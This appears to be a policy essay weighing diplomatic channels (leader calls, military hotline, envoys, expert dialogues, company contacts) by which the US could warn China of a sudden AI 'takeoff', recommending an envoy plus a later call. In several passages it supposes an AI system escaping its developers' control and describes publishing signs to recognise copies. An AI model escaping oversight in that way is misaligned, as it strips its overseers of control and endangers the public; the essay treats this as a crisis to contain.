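Envoys have a better record than any of the telephones. In July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing while reporters believed he was ill in Pakistan, and he opened relations after two decades of hostility. In July 1989, a month after the killings around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing, although Washington had publicly suspended high-level contacts. The director of the CIA made an unannounced trip to China in May 2023, when China had still not resumed the military talks it cancelled after Pelosi's visit.

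An envoy suits the Chinese system. Officials know in advance that he is coming and have time to decide who will meet him. Nobody has to improvise a reply on the telephone, and the leaders can hear the message in private and keep a written copy.

Unofficial dialogues, known as Track 2, have also helped. Before Milley's call in October 2020, retired officers and scholars in these dialogues told the Pentagon about Chinese fears. Without their reports, Milley might not have known how worried Beijing was. But participants have no authority to reveal a state secret, and some of the institutions that supported them have shrunk or closed, including the US Institute of Peace, where both Freeman and McFarland used to work.

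The ratings below are my judgments from this record. They assume a controlled takeoff in a period of fairly good relations.

| Route | Speed | Authority | Technical expertise | Secrecy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader call | A day or more to arrange | Highest | Low | High if neither side announces it | Delayed in 1999; the leaders met three times in 2026 |
| Defense Telephone Link | Reported 48 hours | High on military matters | Low on AI | High | Worked in 2020; refused in 2023 |
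| Incident channel | Unknown; meant to be fast | Probably low | Potentially high | Unknown | None, with no public sign that it works |
| Embassies | Hours to days | Medium | Low | Fairly high | Slow but useful in 2001 |
| Envoy | Two or three days | High with a letter from the president | High if experts travel too | Fairly high | Good in 1971, 1989 and 2023 |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Days to weeks | None | High | Low | Helped in 2020 |
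| Company contacts | Possibly hours | None | Highest | Low | Little known between US and Chinese companies |

Companies know their systems best, but a call from one laboratory to another would be a poor way to announce a takeoff. The American caller couldn't speak for the US government, and Beijing would hear the message second-hand from the Chinese engineer who answered. Company contacts would be more useful after a system escaped, when engineers needed to exchange the signs that identify a copy of it.

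### An envoy and a short call

The evidence favours sending an envoy after the leaders have spoken. The US president would call Xi, or speak to him in person, and say only that an urgent matter concerning AI required a private visit. The envoy would arrive within two or three days with a signed text in both languages and at least one government expert who had tested the system.

Washington should ask for a military call only after the envoy has delivered the message. An unexplained request for the Defense Telephone Link 48 hours earlier could give Chinese generals two days to imagine the worst. Once Xi knew why the Americans wanted to talk, the call could cover whether American forces were preparing for anything, which the generals would care about most. The embassy would hold a sealed copy of the message in case the envoy couldn't travel or Beijing declined the visit.

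In early December 2026 President Trump had an easier option, because he was due to meet Xi at the G20 summit later that month. A meeting was the only route that didn't depend on someone answering the phone. With only interpreters in the room, Trump could have told Xi directly and introduced the expert who would follow up.

Bessent seems a better envoy than Clayton, if the White House has told him about the takeoff and he brings someone who can answer technical questions. Chinese officials know Bessent from his months of negotiations with He Lifeng, but they also associate him with tariffs and are guarded with him as a result. Clayton would know the intelligence better, but because he is an intelligence chief, Chinese officials might wonder whether he had also come to gather information.

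Everyone on the American side would also have to give the same account. In the first week of December 2026, the government and the AI companies showed how easily this can go wrong. On Monday, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era, which outside cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades, while a separate government statement denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. By Saturday, the companies and the White House had coordinated their statements, and a US official was assuring the public that nobody needed to hoard food. If Chinese leaders heard three versions of a takeoff in five days, they would probably believe the most frightening one.

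On the Chinese side, the call must reach someone who can show Xi the text the same day. He Lifeng and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, are the obvious candidates. Xi would then need a scientist he trusts, who is allowed to question the American expert without first reporting each answer to superiors. A general on the Joint Staff would have to be ready for the military call. These people can prepare only if the two governments have named them in advance, which the governments could do without mentioning any breakthrough.

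Freeman and McFarland relay Ruhl's proposal for a text-based line on which the receiving office can confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. This would help because a Chinese duty officer could acknowledge a message without committing the leadership to anything, and Washington would at least know that someone had seen it.

If an AI system escaped, there would be no time to send an envoy. Washington would have to send the same text immediately through the leaders' line, the embassy and whatever incident channel existed, and let the companies call any Chinese engineers they knew. If nobody answered within an hour or two, Washington could publish a description of the system and how to recognise a copy. Khrushchev did something similar in 1962, when he had Radio Moscow broadcast a reply to Kennedy because diplomatic channels were too slow. Publishing would alarm the public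 and might help criminals who wanted a copy, but Chinese engineers could read the warning and start blocking the system while their leaders were still deciding who should reply.
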